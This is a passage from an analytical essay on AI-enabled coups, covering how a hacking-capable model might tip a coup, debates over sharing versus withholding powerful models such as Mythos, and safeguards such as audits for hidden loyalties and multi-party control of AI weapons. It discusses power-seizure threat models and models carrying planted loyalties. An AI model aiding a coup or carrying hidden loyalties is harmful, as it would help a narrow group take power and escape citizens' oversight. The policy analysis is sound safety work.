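Now suppose that a defence minister already has two loyal brigades in the capital. The same attack could stop the president from addressing the public the way Erdoğan did. In the invented example above, other officers would stay in barracks instead of resisting if the attack raised their estimate of the minister's chances from 15 to 25 per cent. AI would then have tipped the balance, but only because the minister already had loyal troops in place. The attack could also backfire, because a minister who silences every channel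 cannot announce a victory either.

A self-described hacker made a similar point in a comment on the essay, writing that motivated people in their twenties can already break into uncomfortably important systems with ordinary tools, and that the exploit is rarely the pivotal action. The Mexican breach fits this description, since control of the agencies did not change.

Another reader expected the first AI-enabled takeovers to happen in "rogue countries". The essay's author thought the most likely targets would have weak state capacity, a few critical digital systems and poor civilian control of the army. History partly supports this. According to Good Authority, 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, while 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that mature democracies almost never have coups.

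*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) offers a reason why some governments are safer from coups than others. When a government has survived earlier attempts, officers know that it is fairly strong. Each officer may then hold back, however unhappy, because he expects the others not to rebel. A lagging model would be most useful to plotters where officers have no such expectation, and the government there may have no better AI system of its own.

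### Taking power and keeping it

Edson Reistad argued in a comment on *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* that lasting tyranny needs strictly weaker AI than human extinction does. In Reistad's view, a stable dictatorship would need mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI that helps the security services, while an AI system that wiped out humanity would have to be more capable than any of these.

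The argument is plausible, and the surveillance example above supports it. But nobody has measured either requirement, so "strictly" is too confident. Dictatorships have also lasted for decades without AI by employing many informers and police officers. AI may reduce the number of people a dictator needs, making tyranny possible for rulers who could not recruit enough of them. The claim also concerns keeping power more than taking it. A ruler who already commands the police can install a surveillance system over several years, while a group of outsiders has no police to act on its results.

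A group that seizes a government may still be well short of total control. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution, including the most powerful government in the world, makes all the important decisions. This is relevant to the risk of one group controlling the whole future, but a successful coup would still be bad for the country's citizens.

### Sharing models and withholding them

If exclusive access is the danger, giving more people access is an obvious remedy. Forethought recommends sharing abilities widely where this is safe and, where it isn't, giving them to several independent parties. Its advice depends on what the AI can do:

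| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise many independent parties |
| AI research | Employees and outside auditors |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| Military research | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

The authors warn that the risk of a coup is very high if only one actor has a dangerous AI capability. Releasing it to everyone could help terrorists or hostile states. Sharing it with trusted companies, auditors and legislators can let them check one another without making it available to the whole world.

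Open-weight models also limit how long a monopoly can last. 80,000 Hours lists laggards catching up as one of the things that could keep power distributed. If open models stay only a few months behind on hacking, an executive who hoards a new hacking ability has only those months before many others have it too. But a coup can take days, so even a short monopoly could be long enough for someone who already had troops and a plan.

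Openly releasing a model makes a coup through exclusive access harder, because opponents and journalists can use the same model. But it helps a leader who wants an obedient AI workforce, because nobody can withdraw the model or make it refuse.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has drawn criticism from people worried about monopoly. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that it began with about 50 partners. Anthropic later extended it to another 150, according to insider.gr's *Σε πάνω από 15 νέες χώρες ανοίγει τα «φτερά» του το Mythos* ("Mythos spreads its wings to more than 15 new countries"). The post-Mythos essay calls the programme a useful precedent but objects that it lets one private company decide which infrastructure matters and whom to trust. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper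 as observing that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project.

One reader of the essay, applying Singh's theory to the programme, argued that the longer Anthropic kept Mythos to itself, the more the model would resemble a country's only radio station, which every plotter wants to seize. The comparison is imperfect because a radio station helps plotters by letting everyone hear the same announcement and know that others have heard it, which a secret list of software flaws does not do. The reader's more practical question was whether Glasswing checks that participants report the flaws they find instead of hoarding or selling them.

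The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that gated releases and export controls may divert money and political attention from patching and resilience. This is a serious drawback because the adoption lag is often longer than the lead gained through secrecy, though a government could fund both.

The programme also follows the order in Forethought's table, with defenders first. But it lacks the independent oversight that Forethought wants at that stage, in which several parties monitor how people use the tools. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski instead proposes a well-funded public research commons with access to the best models and large amounts of computing power. He does not want "openness at all costs", and accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets.

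### The proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or with planting hidden loyalties. Outside auditors would check for such loyalties, and developers would secure their models against their own senior executives. Governments would write similar rules into their contracts. Forethought notes that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. This is an obstacle to a president who depends on a commercial model, but not to one who has downloaded a model.

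The rules for armies would apply whichever model the army used. No single person should command enough AI weapons to stage a coup. Either different officers would control different groups of weapons, or any large group of weapons would act only on orders approved by several people. The army would buy from several suppliers, so that no company could subvert all its systems, and each weapon would have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. A more tentative proposal is to forbid AI weapons to fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

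A determined leader might remove these safeguards, but *AI-enabled coups* argues that many leaders would seize power only if they happened to find an easy opportunity, so safeguards that make it harder could prevent most attempts. Safeguards can also be misused. One reader of the paper imagined leaders who respond to the risk by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that if a coup happens, their side carries it out.

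To guard against that, the authors want legislators from all major parties and independent auditors to see what the most powerful systems can do and how people are using them. Such oversight needs a legislature that the government doesn't control. The authors say they designed their safeguards for democracies, and Davidson acknowledges that coups are most common in countries that are not robust democracies.
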